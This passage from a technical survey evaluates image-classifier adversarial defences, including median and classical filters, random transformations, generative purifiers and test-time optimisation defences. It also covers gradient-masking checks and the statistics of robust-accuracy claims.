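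If s produces a mask, the constant can be a single strength for the whole picture or one mask used for every picture. For a filter of the form A(x)x, the evaluator can average the weight matrices A(x) over many clean pictures to get a fixed linear filter.

Another control gives each picture the setting that s chose for a different clean picture, drawn at random. This keeps the variety of settings but removes their link to each picture's content. If robust accuracy stays the same, the defence benefited from unpredictable settings, which a fixed transformation with random strength could also provide.

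### Working through the checklist

Croce and colleagues add steps for defences that optimise at test time to an earlier checklist by Carlini and colleagues. These added steps suit any preprocessing, and the fixed transformation should go through them too.

A fair comparison starts with transfer attacks from the base classifier, including perturbations that raised its loss without fooling it. AutoAttack is a poor source of these because it returns the original picture when it fails. It also does not try to strengthen a perturbation once the label has changed, so many of its successes are marginal and easy for a defence to undo. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) explains that AutoAttack combines four attacks: two versions of PGD, a boundary attack called FAB, and the query attack Square.

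In the transfer test described earlier, the base classifier alone kept 53.9% accuracy. The defence therefore looked 7 points better than no defence on AutoAttack's images, but the high-loss images showed it was slightly worse.

The evaluator should next try query attacks, starting with the undefended classifier. One defence's designers reported 86.0% accuracy under such attacks both with and without the defence, close to the 88.0% on clean pictures. A gradient attack cut the undefended classifier's accuracy to 63.7%, so their query attack was barely working. Carlini and colleagues also warn that randomised models often defeat query attacks, so surviving one is weak evidence that a random purifier is robust.

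The evaluator then attacks the full defence with several losses and restarts, and tries more than one substitute for the gradient wherever it is missing or vanishes. For random defences, the evaluator averages over draws or fixes the seed. In one of Croce and colleagues' tests, fixing the seed lowered accuracy from 58.4% to 56.4%, so randomness accounted for about 2 points. If the adaptive attack does no better than the transferred pictures, the attack needs more work.

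### Signs of gradient masking

A defence with masked gradients looks robust because the attacker's gradients are missing or misleading. This often leaves traces in a results table. The accuracies below are invented, for a classifier with ten labels:

| Attack | Useful gradients | Masked gradients |
|---|---|---|
| One gradient step, 8/255 | 61% | 58% |
| PGD, 100 steps, 8/255 | 47% | 65% |
| PGD, 200 steps, 8/255 | 47% | 60% |
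| Transfer from the base classifier, 8/255 | 55% | 49% |
| Query attack, 8/255 | 53% | 50% |
| PGD, 100 steps, 16/255 | 18% | 66% |
| PGD, 100 steps, 128/255 | 0% | 41% |

In the last column, a single step lowers accuracy more than 100 steps do, which suggests that PGD is following bad directions. Doubling the number of steps still lowers accuracy, so the attack had not converged. The transfer and query attacks beat PGD even though they use no gradient from the defence. Doubling the perturbation budget from 8/255 to 16/255 doesn't help the attacker, although the larger budget allows every perturbation that the smaller one does.

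The last row is the clearest sign. With a budget of 128/255, an attacker can turn every picture into the same uniform grey, so no defence could keep much more than 10% accuracy. When Lin and colleagues raised the budget to 128/255 for two purifiers, accuracy fell from 70–80% at the smaller budgets to 30% and 35%. They used only ten pages, so the check would have caught only a gross failure.

Such signs also appear in published results. One purifier's designers often found a single gradient step stronger than PGD and reported 51.0% robust accuracy, which Croce and colleagues reduced to 3.7%. *NADD* (Nguyen, Ta and colleagues, 2026) reports that its diffusion purifier keeps 71.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack but only 59.5% under PGD with EOT. A classifier trained on attacked pictures gets 63.4% under AutoAttack and 66.0% under PGD. The purifier therefore leads by nearly 8 points under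 AutoAttack alone, but trails by about 4 when each defence is judged by its lower figure.

Averages can also hide a problem, so Carlini and colleagues advise checking individual images. A query attack should succeed on very few images where a gradient attack fails. They add that a completely ineffective defence could still pass every check on their list.

### How to read out a random defence

A random defence can return a different label each time it runs. The readout is the rule that turns these runs into one answer. The simplest readout uses a single run. A majority vote picks the label that most runs return, while a mean-score readout averages the classifier's probabilities across runs and picks the label with the highest average. Suppose there are two labels, and three runs give the correct one probabilities of 0.55, 0.55 and 0.05. A single run is right two times in three, and a majority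 vote is right, but the mean score picks the wrong label because the correct one averages only 0.38.

Voting over several runs raises accuracy on pictures that single runs usually get right and lowers it on pictures they usually get wrong. Suppose that, under attack, a single run is right 70% of the time on 60 pictures and 30% of the time on another 40. One run per picture gives 54% accuracy on average. A vote over nine runs is right about 90% of the time on the first group and 10% on the second, which gives 58%. If the group sizes were swapped, voting would lower accuracy from 46% to 42%.

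The readout also affects how much a defence lowers the score on clean pictures. On questions about text in photographs, one of Lin and colleagues' purifiers lowered the score by 10.8 points when they scored four runs separately and averaged the results, but by 4.0 points when they took a vote over 20 runs. The choice of readout therefore changes which fixed setting is the right match for the purifier, so they chose each defence's readout on clean pictures before comparing robustness. A fair test would also give added noise, the obvious random fixed transformation, as many runs as the purifier, and aim the attack at the readout the defender uses.

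Even a good readout may not help if the attacker can keep submitting the same picture. If a single run is right 70% of the time, the chance of at least one wrong answer in ten submissions is 97%.

### How many test pictures a claim needs

Measured accuracy also depends on which pictures happen to be in the test set. For an accuracy p on n pictures, the 95% interval extends about

1.96 √( p(1 − p) / n )

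on either side. With 512 pictures and 60% accuracy, that is 4.2 points, so the interval runs from 55.8% to 64.2%.

Nguyen and colleagues claim 44.23% robust accuracy on ImageNet, 2.07 points above the previous best. They tested on 512 pictures, so the gain amounts to about eleven pictures. Their margin of ±0.67 comes from running each configuration with seven seeds on the same pictures, so it reflects the purifier's randomness and not the choice of pictures. They took the previous best figure from the paper that reported it. If the two results are treated as independent samples of 512 pictures, the interval for the difference extends about 6 points either side, so the improvement may be real but these results do not establish it.

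To shrink that interval to 2 points at 60% accuracy, each defence would have to be tested on about 4,600 pictures. This would be slow for a diffusion purifier. Nguyen and colleagues' purifier takes 1.08 seconds per ImageNet picture, so an attack with 20 steps and 20 draws per step needs over seven minutes per picture for the forward passes alone. Processing 4,600 pictures one at a time would take 23 days.

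A paired comparison can get more out of the same pictures. The evaluator runs both defences on all 512 and counts the pictures that only one of them withstands. If the first defence alone withstands b pictures and the second alone withstands c, the difference in accuracy is (b − c)/n, and its 95% interval extends about

1.96 √( b + c − (b − c)²/n ) / n

on either side. Pictures that both withstand, or neither, cancel out of the difference.

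Suppose the first defence withstands 307 of 500 pictures and the second withstands 297, a gap of 2 points. If 14 pictures defeat only the second defence (b = 14) and 4 defeat only the first (c = 4), the interval runs from 0.3 to 3.6 points, and the first defence is probably better. If b = 60 and c = 50, the gap is the same but the interval runs from −2.1 to 6.0 points, so the result is inconclusive. Pairing therefore helps most when the two defences fail on nearly the same pictures, which is likely when they differ only in whether a setting is estimated from each picture or held constant.

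Picking the best of several fixed settings adds uncertainty to the comparison. Lin and colleagues handle this by resampling their test pages 10,000 times, keeping each page's results together and finding the best fixed transformation again in every resample. They also repeat their main comparisons on pages they did not use to choose the settings.

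## Median filters and classical denoisers against blur, compression and projection

Engineers had simple filters, both input-dependent and fixed, long before anyone studied adversarial examples, and these filters were among the first defences researchers tried. They take almost no compute, and one can work out small cases by hand.

### Filters that depend on the picture

Xu and colleagues used median filters with windows of 2×2 and 3×3 pixels. A 2×2 window has two middle values, and they took the larger. The filter removes isolated specks but keeps straight edges sharp, because most of the window lies on the pixel's own side of the edge. It also erases lines one pixel wide, which fill only three of the nine pixels in a 3×3 window.

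Non-local means averages each patch with similar patches from a wider area, using the weights described earlier. In one setting, Xu and colleagues compared 3×3 patches within an 11×11 area. Averaging many similar patches cancels random noise, but it does not remove a single pixel with an extreme value. Patches containing that pixel look unlike any others nearby, so the filter has almost nothing to average them with.

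Total variation minimisation searches for the picture z that minimises

‖M ⊙ (z − x)‖₂ + λ · TV(z).

M selects the pixels of x that z has to match, TV(z) adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, and λ sets the strength. Flattening a row of eight pixels that alternates between 98 and 102 lowers the total variation by 28 and moves each pixel by 2 levels. Flattening a row with a single step in the middle, from 100 to 124, lowers it by only 24 and moves each pixel by 12 levels. The search therefore removes the ripple and keeps the step. Guo and colleagues drew M at random and set λ to 0.03.

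The image quilting defence replaces each 5×5 patch of the input with one chosen at random from its K closest matches in a database of clean patches, then joins overlapping patches along the seams where they differ least. Every pixel in the output comes from a clean patch, but the attacker still influences which patches the defence picks.

Wavelet thresholding represents a picture as averages and differences at several scales, sets the small differences to zero and converts the result back to pixels. For example, the pixel pair 100 and 108 has an average of 104 and a half-difference of 4. With a threshold of 5, both pixels become 104. The pair 100 and 124 has a half-difference of 12, which is above the threshold, so both pixels keep their values. With one threshold for all pictures, the method is close to JPEG, which also applies the same rule to every coefficient. Versions that estimate the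 threshold from the noise in each picture are clearly input-dependent.

### Blur, rounding, compression and projection

A 3×3 mean filter, or box blur, gives all nine pixels in its window equal weight, while a Gaussian blur gives nearer pixels more.

Bit-depth reduction to b bits multiplies a value between 0 and 1 by 2^b − 1, rounds it, and divides by the same number. With one bit, values below 0.5 become 0 and the rest become 1. Xu and colleagues point out that an attacker could exploit this by making a picture whose pixels are all 0.49 or 0.51. It looks plain grey, but one-bit rounding can turn it into any black-and-white picture the attacker wants.

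JPEG splits the picture into 8×8 blocks and describes each block as a sum of 64 wave patterns, from coarse to fine. It then rounds each pattern's coefficient to the nearest multiple of a step size, with larger steps for most of the finer patterns. Lower quality settings make all the steps larger. If the step is 20, a coefficient of 28 rounds to 20, but an attacker who raises the original coefficient to 31 makes it round to 40.

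PCA projection computes

g(x) = μ + UUᵀ(x − μ),

where μ is the average training picture and the columns of U are the k directions in which clean pictures vary most. If δ is a combination of those directions, UUᵀδ = δ and the perturbation passes unchanged. An informed attacker therefore searches only among such perturbations. The projection helps only if the classifier's weakest directions are among those it discards.

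### One 3×3 window

Suppose every pixel in a flat region has the value 100, and an attacker raises one of them to 190. Each 3×3 window that contains this pixel also contains eight values of 100, so the median filter returns 100 everywhere and removes the change. The mean filter returns 110 at nine pixels, which spreads the change over the area at one ninth of its strength.

If the attacker adds and subtracts 8 in a checkerboard pattern on a flat patch of value 100, a 3×3 window centred on a raised pixel contains five values of 108 and four of 92. The median is 108, and the mean is 100 + (5 × 8 − 4 × 8)/9, or about 100.9. On a flat patch, the median filter therefore leaves a checkerboard of ±ε unchanged, while the mean filter reduces its amplitude to ε/9.

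Other patterns also get through the median filter. With vertical stripes one pixel wide, a window centred on a raised stripe contains three raised pixels and six lowered ones, so the filter returns 92. The perturbation changes sign but keeps its full strength, whereas the mean filter reduces it to a third of its strength. A 2×2 median filter that takes the larger middle value turns the checkerboard into a uniform brightening by 8. If the attacker brightens the whole region by 8, the change passes through both the mean and the median.

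The median filter is stronger against an attacker who can change only a few pixels, while the mean filter is stronger against fine patterns that cover the whole image. An attacker who knows the filter will look for patterns that it lets through, but whether any of those patterns also fools the classifier depends on the classifier.

### Early tests against attackers who did not know the filter

Xu and colleagues called their method feature squeezing because it reduces the number of distinct inputs an attacker can use. For each of three classifiers, they took the first 100 pictures it labelled correctly and ran up to eleven attacks on the classifier without the filters. They then passed the attacked pictures through the filters.

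On MNIST, a set of small greyscale handwritten digits, the results match the 3×3 example. Averaged over the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks, accuracy was 88% with one-bit rounding and 44% with a 3×3 median filter. Averaged over the ℓ0 attacks, it was 25% with rounding and 72% with the median filter. Accuracy on clean digits was nearly the same, at 99.3% with rounding and 99.0% with the median filter.

Rounding does well here because the digits are almost black and white. A change of 0.3 cannot move a pixel across the 0.5 threshold if its value starts below 0.2 or above 0.8. This protection holds even if the attacker knows the fixed rule. Photographs have many pixels near every rounding threshold, so rounding doesn't protect them in the same way.

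The CIFAR-10 results below are also averages over the attacks of each type:

| Preprocessing | Clean accuracy | ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks | ℓ0 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.8% | 3.6% | 0.0% |
| Rounding to 5 bits | 94.6% | 26.9% | 9.5% |
| Rounding to 4 bits | 93.1% | 61.9% | 15.0% |
| Non-local means | 91.2% | 69.3% | 24.5% |
| 2×2 median filter | 89.3% | 73.9% | 83.3% |

Under the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks, every gain in robustness comes with a loss of clean accuracy, so the input-dependent filters may lead only because they alter the image more. The comparison does not test this, because it includes no blur or stronger rounding rule that matches their clean accuracy. The median filter's lead under the ℓ0 attacks is too large to be explained by how much it alters the image. Non-local means did badly against the ℓ0 attacks, as expected of a filter that does not remove isolated specks.

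The ImageNet results allow one comparison at equal clean accuracy, between non-local means and the 2×2 median filter. Both filters are input-dependent, and both kept 65.4% clean accuracy. The median filter was 11 points more accurate across all attacks, but only about 3 points more accurate across the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks.

Even against an unaware attacker, the filters worked much less well against some attacks than others. On CIFAR-10, the 2×2 median filter restored accuracy to 84% or more against an ℓ∞ attack that searches for the smallest perturbation, but only to 56% against a basic iterative attack similar to PGD. Xu and colleagues measured smaller perturbations from the basic attack on this dataset, in both ℓ∞ and ℓ2 norm, which doesn't support their suspected explanation that it makes larger changes.

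Guo and colleagues tested on ImageNet with a classifier that labels 76% of clean pictures correctly. Against attackers unaware of the preprocessing, total variation minimisation and quilting restored accuracy to 30–40%. Averaging predictions over 30 random crops, a fixed transformation, restored it to 40–60%. However, the classifier's training included random crops but no quilted pictures.

They therefore trained new classifiers on transformed pictures. Quilting then appeared to stop 80–90% of attacks, but the attacker had built those perturbations against the original classifier. When they attacked the retrained classifiers directly, still without the preprocessing, the accuracies were much lower:

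| Attack | Random crops | Total variation | Quilting |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.4% | 66.3% | 69.7% |
| One gradient step | 49.5% | 31.4% | 39.6% |
| Several gradient steps | 43.9% | 41.0% | 33.2% |
| DeepFool | 44.9% | 44.7% | 34.5% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 41.1% | 48.4% | 30.5% |

DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack both look for small ℓ2 perturbations. Random cropping did best against three of the four attacks, and its clean accuracy was within one point of that of total variation minimisation. Cropping had the advantage of averaging over many crops, but this simple random rule still did about as well as or better than the two most elaborate classical denoisers in this early test.

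Guo and colleagues nonetheless expected the elaborate methods, total variation minimisation and quilting, to last longer. They argued that a strong defence should be both random and impossible to differentiate, and these two methods met both conditions. They predicted that median filters would be weak because an attacker can differentiate through them.

### What informed attackers did to these filters

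He et al. measured how much an attacker has to change an image when the attack takes the filter into account. This helps compare weak defences, whose accuracies may all fall to zero under a fixed limit on perturbation size. Successful perturbations had an average ℓ2 length of 0.214 against the undefended CIFAR-10 classifier and 0.205 against the classifier with a 2×2 median filter. The same filter had raised accuracy from near zero to 77% over all of Xu et al.'s attacks, but it gave no measurable protection once the attacker differentiated through it.

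The results on MNIST were similar. The average length was 1.38 without a filter, 1.57 with a 2×2 median and 1.29 with a 3×3 median. With a 5×5 median it fell to 0.61, so the filter made the classifier easier to fool. A window that large probably erases parts of thin pen strokes, which brings different digits closer together.

Bit-depth reduction looks stronger in the same experiments. Rounding to 3 bits raised the average perturbation length on CIFAR-10 to 0.945, but the attack never optimised the rounded picture directly. Another experiment in the same paper confirms that 0.945 overestimates the perturbation needed. He and colleagues attacked a detector that runs the classifier on the original picture, the 3-bit version and the median-filtered version, and rejects the picture if the predictions differ too much. They beat it on every picture, with an average perturbation length of 0.601.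 To pass the detector, the 3-bit version had to receive nearly the same wrong prediction as the original, so these smaller perturbations would almost always have fooled rounding alone.

One-bit rounding on MNIST resisted attack better, with an average perturbation length of 3.86. Flipping a pixel that is nearly black or white takes a change of about 0.5, so a perturbation of that length can flip around 60 of a digit's 784 pixels. This attack had the same weakness, so 3.86 is still an upper limit on the average length an attacker needs.

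Xu and colleagues preferred a detector as a defence and never recommended a single filter. They reported that their detector caught 98% of successful attacks on MNIST, and about 85% on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, when attackers were unaware of it. When they made the MNIST detector's threshold much stricter, He and colleagues' attack succeeded on 68% of digits rather than all of them. When they limited the perturbation to 0.3 per pixel, success fell to 1%. The 1% is weak evidence of robustness, because they seem to have clipped perturbations from an attack with no limit, and an attack that optimised within the limit could do better.

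Randomly moving the rounding cutoff around 0.5 reduced the attack's success rate from 68% to 17%. An attacker who optimised against cutoffs of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 at once raised it to 46.5%, but the perturbations became larger and often obvious.

Athalye and colleagues attacked total variation minimisation and quilting by combining BPDA with EOT. They used the smallest budget that Guo and colleagues had considered, a perturbation whose norm is 1% of the image's, which changes a typical pixel by one or two brightness levels. At this budget, the strongest of the defences had kept over 60% accuracy against an unaware attacker. The new attack reduced this to 0% and produced the wrong label the attackers chose every time. Athalye and colleagues note that quilting may hold up better against an attacker who doesn't know exactly how it chooses patches.

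JPEG, bit-depth reduction and random crops also failed against informed attacks, so this experiment cannot rank input-dependent filters against fixed ones. The measurements by He et al. are more informative because they do not fall to the minimum, and they show no advantage for the median filter under an ℓ2 attack.

### A projection fitted to each picture

A PCA projection uses the same directions for every picture. Shukla, Turaga and Anand (2020), in *GraCIAS*, instead compute new directions for each test picture:

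1. Draw between 10 and 60 random 7×7 blurring kernels, each with non-negative weights that add up to 1.
2. Blur the test picture with each kernel.
3. Run PCA on the blurred copies and keep enough directions to retain between 60% and 95% of their variance, with the percentage drawn at random.
4. Project the test picture onto those directions and convert the result back to pixels.

Apart from a possible constant shift, GraCIAS outputs a weighted sum of blurred copies of the test picture. This is equivalent to passing the picture through a single 7×7 linear filter whose kernel is the same weighted sum of the blur kernels. The picture and the random draws determine the filter's weights. The natural fixed comparison is one 7×7 filter used for all pictures, chosen to reduce clean accuracy by the same amount.

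Shukla and colleagues argue that an attacker cannot move the chosen directions far. Let X hold the blurred copies of the clean picture as columns, and let ΔX be the change that the attack causes in them. The distance d between the clean and attacked subspaces, scaled so that its maximum is 1, satisfies

d ≤ ‖ΔX‖_F / σ_min(X),

where ‖ΔX‖_F is the square root of the sum of squared entries and σ_min(X) is the smallest singular value of X. The bound is useful only if σ_min is well above zero, and they argue that it reaches zero only in unusual cases, such as a picture of one uniform colour. But a 7×7 kernel has only 49 weights. With 50 or more kernels, the blurred copies are always linearly dependent and σ_min is exactly zero. That covers 11 of the 51 possible numbers of kernels.

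Even a tight bound would not show that the defence removes the perturbation δ. The chosen filter processes δ along with the rest of the attacked image, and two nearly identical filters can both fail to remove it.

In their main test of an informed attacker, Shukla and colleagues used BPDA with 40 steps and a budget of 16/255 on ImageNet. GraCIAS kept between 19.7% and 41.9% accuracy on four standard classifiers. JPEG kept 9.8% on one of them and 0% on the other three. Adding EOT reduced the lowest GraCIAS accuracy only from 19.7% to 19.1%.

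There are good reasons to doubt that the defence is this robust. The best figure, 41.9%, is for a ResNet-50 classifier whose clean accuracy GraCIAS lowers from about 76% to 53%. If that figure is right, an attacker who can change every pixel by 16 levels would lower the accuracy of an ordinary classifier by only 11 more points, even though its only protection is a single linear filter. In another test, with 5×5 kernels, accuracy rose from 17.4% to 18.9% when the attack budget doubled from 8/255 to 16/255, which is a sign of gradient masking.

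The attack probably failed because it treated the blur as the identity in the backward pass, which can give a gradient that points the wrong way. A better attack would record the 7×7 filter chosen at each step, use its exact gradient and average over the random draws. It would ignore only how the image affects the choice of filter.

The loss of clean accuracy also makes the comparison with JPEG uneven. Shukla and colleagues did not test a fixed PCA projection or a fixed blur that loses 16 to 23 points of clean accuracy. Even if the attack had been strong, the result would not show that fitting the projection to each picture helps.

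### Random choices among fixed transformations

Random crops, rotations and resizing make preprocessing unpredictable without making it depend on the image. In *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* (2022), Gao, Shumailov and colleagues tested how much this randomness hinders an attacker.

The first defence tested rotates each picture by a random angle of up to 90 degrees in either direction. With 50 gradient computations per picture, an attacker could take 10 steps and average the gradient over five random rotations at each, or take 50 steps with one random rotation each. Both attacks fooled the classifier on all 1,000 ImageNet pictures at a budget of 8/255. When the attacker had to produce a particular wrong label, both succeeded 99% of the time.

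Gao and colleagues then repeated earlier attacks on random defences, this time without EOT. These defences were less random in practice than their designers believed. Against the defence of Guo and colleagues, the original attack used 30,000 gradients per picture and always succeeded. An attack with smaller steps and no averaging used 1,000 gradients and succeeded 99.0% of the time. Against random resizing and padding, 200 gradients were enough for 100% success. Many small steps have much the same effect as averaging, since the errors from individual draws cancel out.

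More randomness causes the classifier to misclassify some clean pictures, so the defender retrains it on transformed ones. If the classifier learned to give every picture the same label with and without the transformation, the transformation could no longer protect it. Gao and colleagues call this a trade-off between robustness and invariance.

They illustrate it with a classifier that sees a single number x. The two classes are equally common, and x is normally distributed with variance 1 around −1 for one class and +1 for the other. The undefended classifier puts its boundary at 0. The defence adds random noise with mean 1 and variance σ². The attacker can shift x by up to ε. With ε = 0.5 and σ = 1, their formulas give:

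| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Correct answers that survive the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |
| Noise, boundary at 0 | 71.1% | 60.9% | 85.7% |
| Noise, boundary moved to 1 | 76.0% | 63.8% | 83.9% |
| Same, majority vote over many draws | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |

Gao and colleagues measure robustness by the last column. Adding noise raises it at first, retraining removes part of the gain, and the majority vote removes the rest. They prove that, under their assumptions, this measure strictly decreases as the classifier becomes more invariant. They also report that robustness fell in experiments on real images when they fine-tuned classifiers on the defence's output.

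The robust accuracy column counts every input, and the noise never raises it above the undefended 69.1%. The noise improves the last column only because the classifier now gets many of the vulnerable inputs wrong before anyone attacks them. This toy example has one dimension and a very simple defence, so it does not rule out that random transformations can raise robust accuracy. It does show why a robustness score computed only on correctly classified pictures can be misleading when two defences reduce clean accuracy by different amounts.

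The same concern applies to input-dependent filters. If a defender retrains a classifier on median-filtered images until filtering no longer changes its predictions, even on attacked images, the filter offers no protection, and any remaining robustness comes from the retrained classifier.

Later defences tried to make the randomness much harder to average out. BaRT draws a random subset from 25 transformations and applies them in random order. The original paper reported 36% accuracy on ImageNet against an informed attacker when BaRT applied ten transformations at a time. According to Gao and colleagues, other researchers broke it about three years later with a more elaborate attack.

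*DRIFT* trains four small filters so that their gradients point in different directions. An attacker who optimises against one filter should then make little progress against the others. Its theorem covers only perturbations built against a single filter, but an informed attacker would optimise against all four. If the four gradients have unit length and are orthogonal, a step of length 1 along their sum raises the loss through each filter by half as much as a step of the same length aimed at that filter alone. To first order, the attacker therefore needs about twice the ℓ2 budget. This is much less protection than the theorem implies against an attacker who uses only one filter.

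The same work compares the learned filters with JPEG and DiffPure against an attacker who knows only the base classifier. Under AutoAttack at 4/255 on ImageNet, the learned filters kept 74.3% accuracy, DiffPure kept 67.0% and JPEG at quality 75 kept 14.3%. The filters had an advantage because their training included perturbations built, like the test attack, against the base classifier alone.

The JPEG baseline also looks doubtful. At quality 50, clean accuracy was 45.0%, compared with 84.7% for the learned filters. Lin and colleagues found that JPEG at the same quality lowered clean performance by 5 points. Their shopping agent is a different system, but a 40-point gap is large enough to suggest a fault in the baseline. An informed comparison at equal loss of clean performance would need a working JPEG step and enough draws from the learned filters for the attack to converge.

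## Defences that optimise each input at test time

Median filters and non-local means compute their output with a formula. Other input-dependent defences solve a small optimisation problem for every picture before classifying it:

g(x) = argmin E(u), over pictures u near x.

E is a score that should be low for clean pictures and high for attacked ones. The defender takes a limited number of gradient steps to lower E, so g(x) is the last picture reached rather than the exact minimum. The ideal E would be the classification loss, but computing it requires the true label, which the defender doesn't have. The defender therefore uses a substitute, and an attacker can search for pictures that have a low E but are still misclassified.

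### Projecting onto a generative model

A generative adversarial network (GAN) includes a generator G, which turns a short list of random numbers z into a picture. Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa (2018), in *Defense-GAN*, proposed replacing the input with the closest picture that the generator can produce:

z* = argmin ‖G(z) − x‖², g(x) = G(z*).

The search has three steps:

1. Draw R random starting points for z.
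2. From each one, take L gradient steps that reduce the squared distance between G(z) and x.
3. Classify the generated picture that ends up closest to x.

The restarts matter because many searches end at a poor match. On clean MNIST digits, with 100 steps, one classifier's accuracy was 70.4% with one start and 98.1% with ten. Too many steps can reduce accuracy. Against a one-step attack built on a substitute classifier, accuracy rose from 79.6% with 25 steps to 93.3% with 400, then fell to 90.8% with 1,600. Samangouei and colleagues explain that a long search starts to reproduce parts of the perturbation.

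The designers also argued that the loop makes gradient attacks impractical, because the attacker has to differentiate through every step. Their results suggest that the loop was masking gradients. With a budget of 0.3 per pixel, the one-step attack left four classifiers with 88% to 94% accuracy when the attacker had only a substitute classifier. When the attacker knew everything, including the random starting points, accuracy rose to between 96% and 99%. Extra knowledge cannot make a competent attack weaker, because the attacker can ignore it. Athalye and colleagues see another sign of masking in the designers' strongest attack, which fooled at most 30% of pictures even with no limit on the size of the perturbation.

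The adversarial digits described earlier, which were among the generator's own outputs, were on average less than 1.5 times as far from the originals as those needed to fool the unprotected classifier. Even a perfect projection would therefore have added little protection.

Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017), in *PixelDefend*, used a different generative model, PixelCNN, which estimates how probable each pixel value is given the pixels before it. Their defence looks for the most probable picture within a distance ε_d of the input:

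maximise p(u), subject to ‖u − x‖∞ ≤ ε_d.

An exact search would take far too long, so PixelDefend goes through the image row by row and replaces each colour value with the most probable one within the allowed range. With ε_d = 16, a value of 120 can become anything from 104 to 136.

On CIFAR-10, PixelDefend lowered an ordinary classifier's clean accuracy from 92% to 85% and kept 46% accuracy at 8/255 against attacks on the classifier alone. Song and colleagues also attacked the whole system by unrolling the purification, which took ten hours for 100 pictures and returned them unchanged. This result shows only that the attack's gradient vanished, though they counted it as evidence that adversarial examples for the full system are hard to find. As described earlier, BPDA reduced the 46% to 9%. Athalye and colleagues also tried PixelDefend with an adversarially trained classifier and found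 that it added no robustness.

### Minimising a loss that needs no label

A self-supervised task is one whose correct answer comes from the picture itself, such as working out how far someone has rotated it. Shi, Holtz and Mishne (2021), in *Online Adversarial Purification based on Self-Supervised Learning*, start from the idea that a perturbation that disrupts classification will also disrupt such a task. Their defence, SOAP, trains one network on both tasks at once, minimising L_class + α · L_aux, where L_aux is the self-supervised loss and α is its weight. At test time it runs PGD in reverse, changing the picture to lower L_aux:

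u_{t+1} = Π( u_t − γ · sign(∇L_aux(u_t)) ).

Here γ is the step size, and Π keeps the correction within the purifier's own budget. Shi and colleagues tried three losses:

- **Reconstruction:** the squared distance between the picture and the network's reconstruction of it from a noisy copy.
- **Rotation:** the error in predicting whether the picture has been turned by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees.
- **Label consistency:** ‖f(a₁(u)) − f(a₂(u))‖², where a₁ and a₂ are two random alterations of the picture, such as crops.

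The defender does not know the attacker's budget, so SOAP tries several correction budgets for each picture and keeps the smallest one that minimises L_aux.

Mao, Chiquier and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks are Reversible with Natural Supervision*, leave the classifier unchanged and train a small extra network on its internal features. They use a contrastive loss, which trains the extra network to give similar outputs for altered copies of the same picture and different outputs for different pictures. Attacks on the classifier raise this loss, and the defence takes up to 40 gradient steps on the input to lower it, a process the designers call a reverse attack.

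They argue that an informed attacker is in a "lose-lose situation". To get past the defence, the attacker has to keep the contrastive loss low as well as fool the classifier, and maximises

L_class − λ · L_contrast.

The second term uses up part of the budget, as in the earlier two-term attacks. Setting λ to zero gives the ordinary attack, which ignores the defence, so with a well-chosen λ this attack is at least as strong as the ordinary one. But Croce and colleagues note that it was weaker in the designers' tests, which suggests a problem with the attack.

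Mao and colleagues also prove that their method raises an upper bound on accuracy. A higher upper bound does not guarantee higher accuracy, and the proof assumes that the self-supervised label carries information about the class beyond what the attacked picture contains. That assumption is hard to accept for this task because the label only records which altered copies came from the same picture, so it is the same for a cat as for a dog.

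### Using the classifier's own gradient

*Combating Adversaries with Anti-Adversaries* (2021), by Alfarra and colleagues, needs no extra network. The defence first records the label ŷ that the classifier gives to the input, then looks for a change γ that makes the classifier more confident in it:

γ = argmin L(f(x + γ), ŷ), g(x) = x + γ.

In practice, this takes two gradient steps. As Croce and colleagues point out, making a classifier more confident in its own predictions does not move its decision boundary, so the defence repeats every error of the classifier. If an attacked picture of a cat gets 55% for "dog" and 45% for "cat", the defence might raise "dog" to 99%, which is still wrong. If the classifier gives 60% to "cat", the defence raises that instead and leaves the correct answer unchanged. Very rarely, a step is large enough to change the label by accident, and smaller steps prevent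 this.

The defence makes the loss surface flatter. The gradient of the loss shrinks as the probability of the true label approaches 1. Once the computer rounds that probability to exactly 1, the gradient is zero, so PGD has no gradient to follow. The Square attack has the same problem because it relies on the classifier's scores.

Hedge Defense does nearly the opposite, changing the input to raise the loss summed over all possible labels. Its designers reason that wrongly classified images have stronger gradients, so the change should undo wrong predictions more easily than right ones.

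*One Man's Trash is Another Man's Treasure* (Xiao and Zheng, 2019) aims to make gradients unusable. Its defence turns every input into an adversarial example for a second, simpler classifier, targeting the label to which that classifier assigns the lowest probability. The defence may change each pixel by up to 0.2, or 51 brightness levels. The main classifier trains on pictures altered in the same way.

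They found that an attacker using BPDA succeeded when the defence took at most two steps but hardly ever when it took more than four. They explained that errors build up because each step needs its own approximation. They also showed that a tiny change to the input either leaves the output where it was or moves it to a different local minimum. Both findings concern how hard the gradient is to estimate, not how many harmful perturbations exist. An attacker can also avoid the build-up of errors across steps by approximating the whole loop at once. Some of the robustness may come from training on heavily altered images, and testing the main classifier without the preprocessing would help show how much.

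### Nine defences re-tested

In 2022, Croce and colleagues re-tested nine defences that optimise at test time, including SOAP, the reverse attack, the anti-adversary layer and Hedge Defense. The other five were:

- **SODEF**, which adds a layer that solves a differential equation, designed so that small disturbances die out.
- **Closed-loop control**, which corrects the values inside the network so that they stay close to patterns learned from clean pictures.
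- **Inference with manifold transformation (IMF)**, which takes one gradient step to make a picture look clean to a discriminator, a network that tells attacked pictures from clean ones.
- **AID-purifier**, which takes ten such steps using a different discriminator.
- **Adaptive denoising purification (ADP)**, which adds random noise, removes it in ten steps with a neural network, and averages the classifier's predictions over ten runs.

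SODEF and closed-loop control are not strictly preprocessing, because they change the classifier's internal computation rather than its input. All results are for CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, except for closed-loop control, which was tested at only 2/255. "Classifier alone" is the robust accuracy of the same classifier without test-time optimisation, and the last column compares each defence's running time with that classifier's.

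| Defence | Reported | Re-measured | Classifier alone | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SODEF | 57.8% | 52.2% | 53.9% | 2× |
| Closed-loop control | 50% | 5.6% | 0.0% | 59× |
| Hedge Defense | 65.7% | 61.0% | 63.0% | 46× |
| Anti-adversary layer | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 8× |
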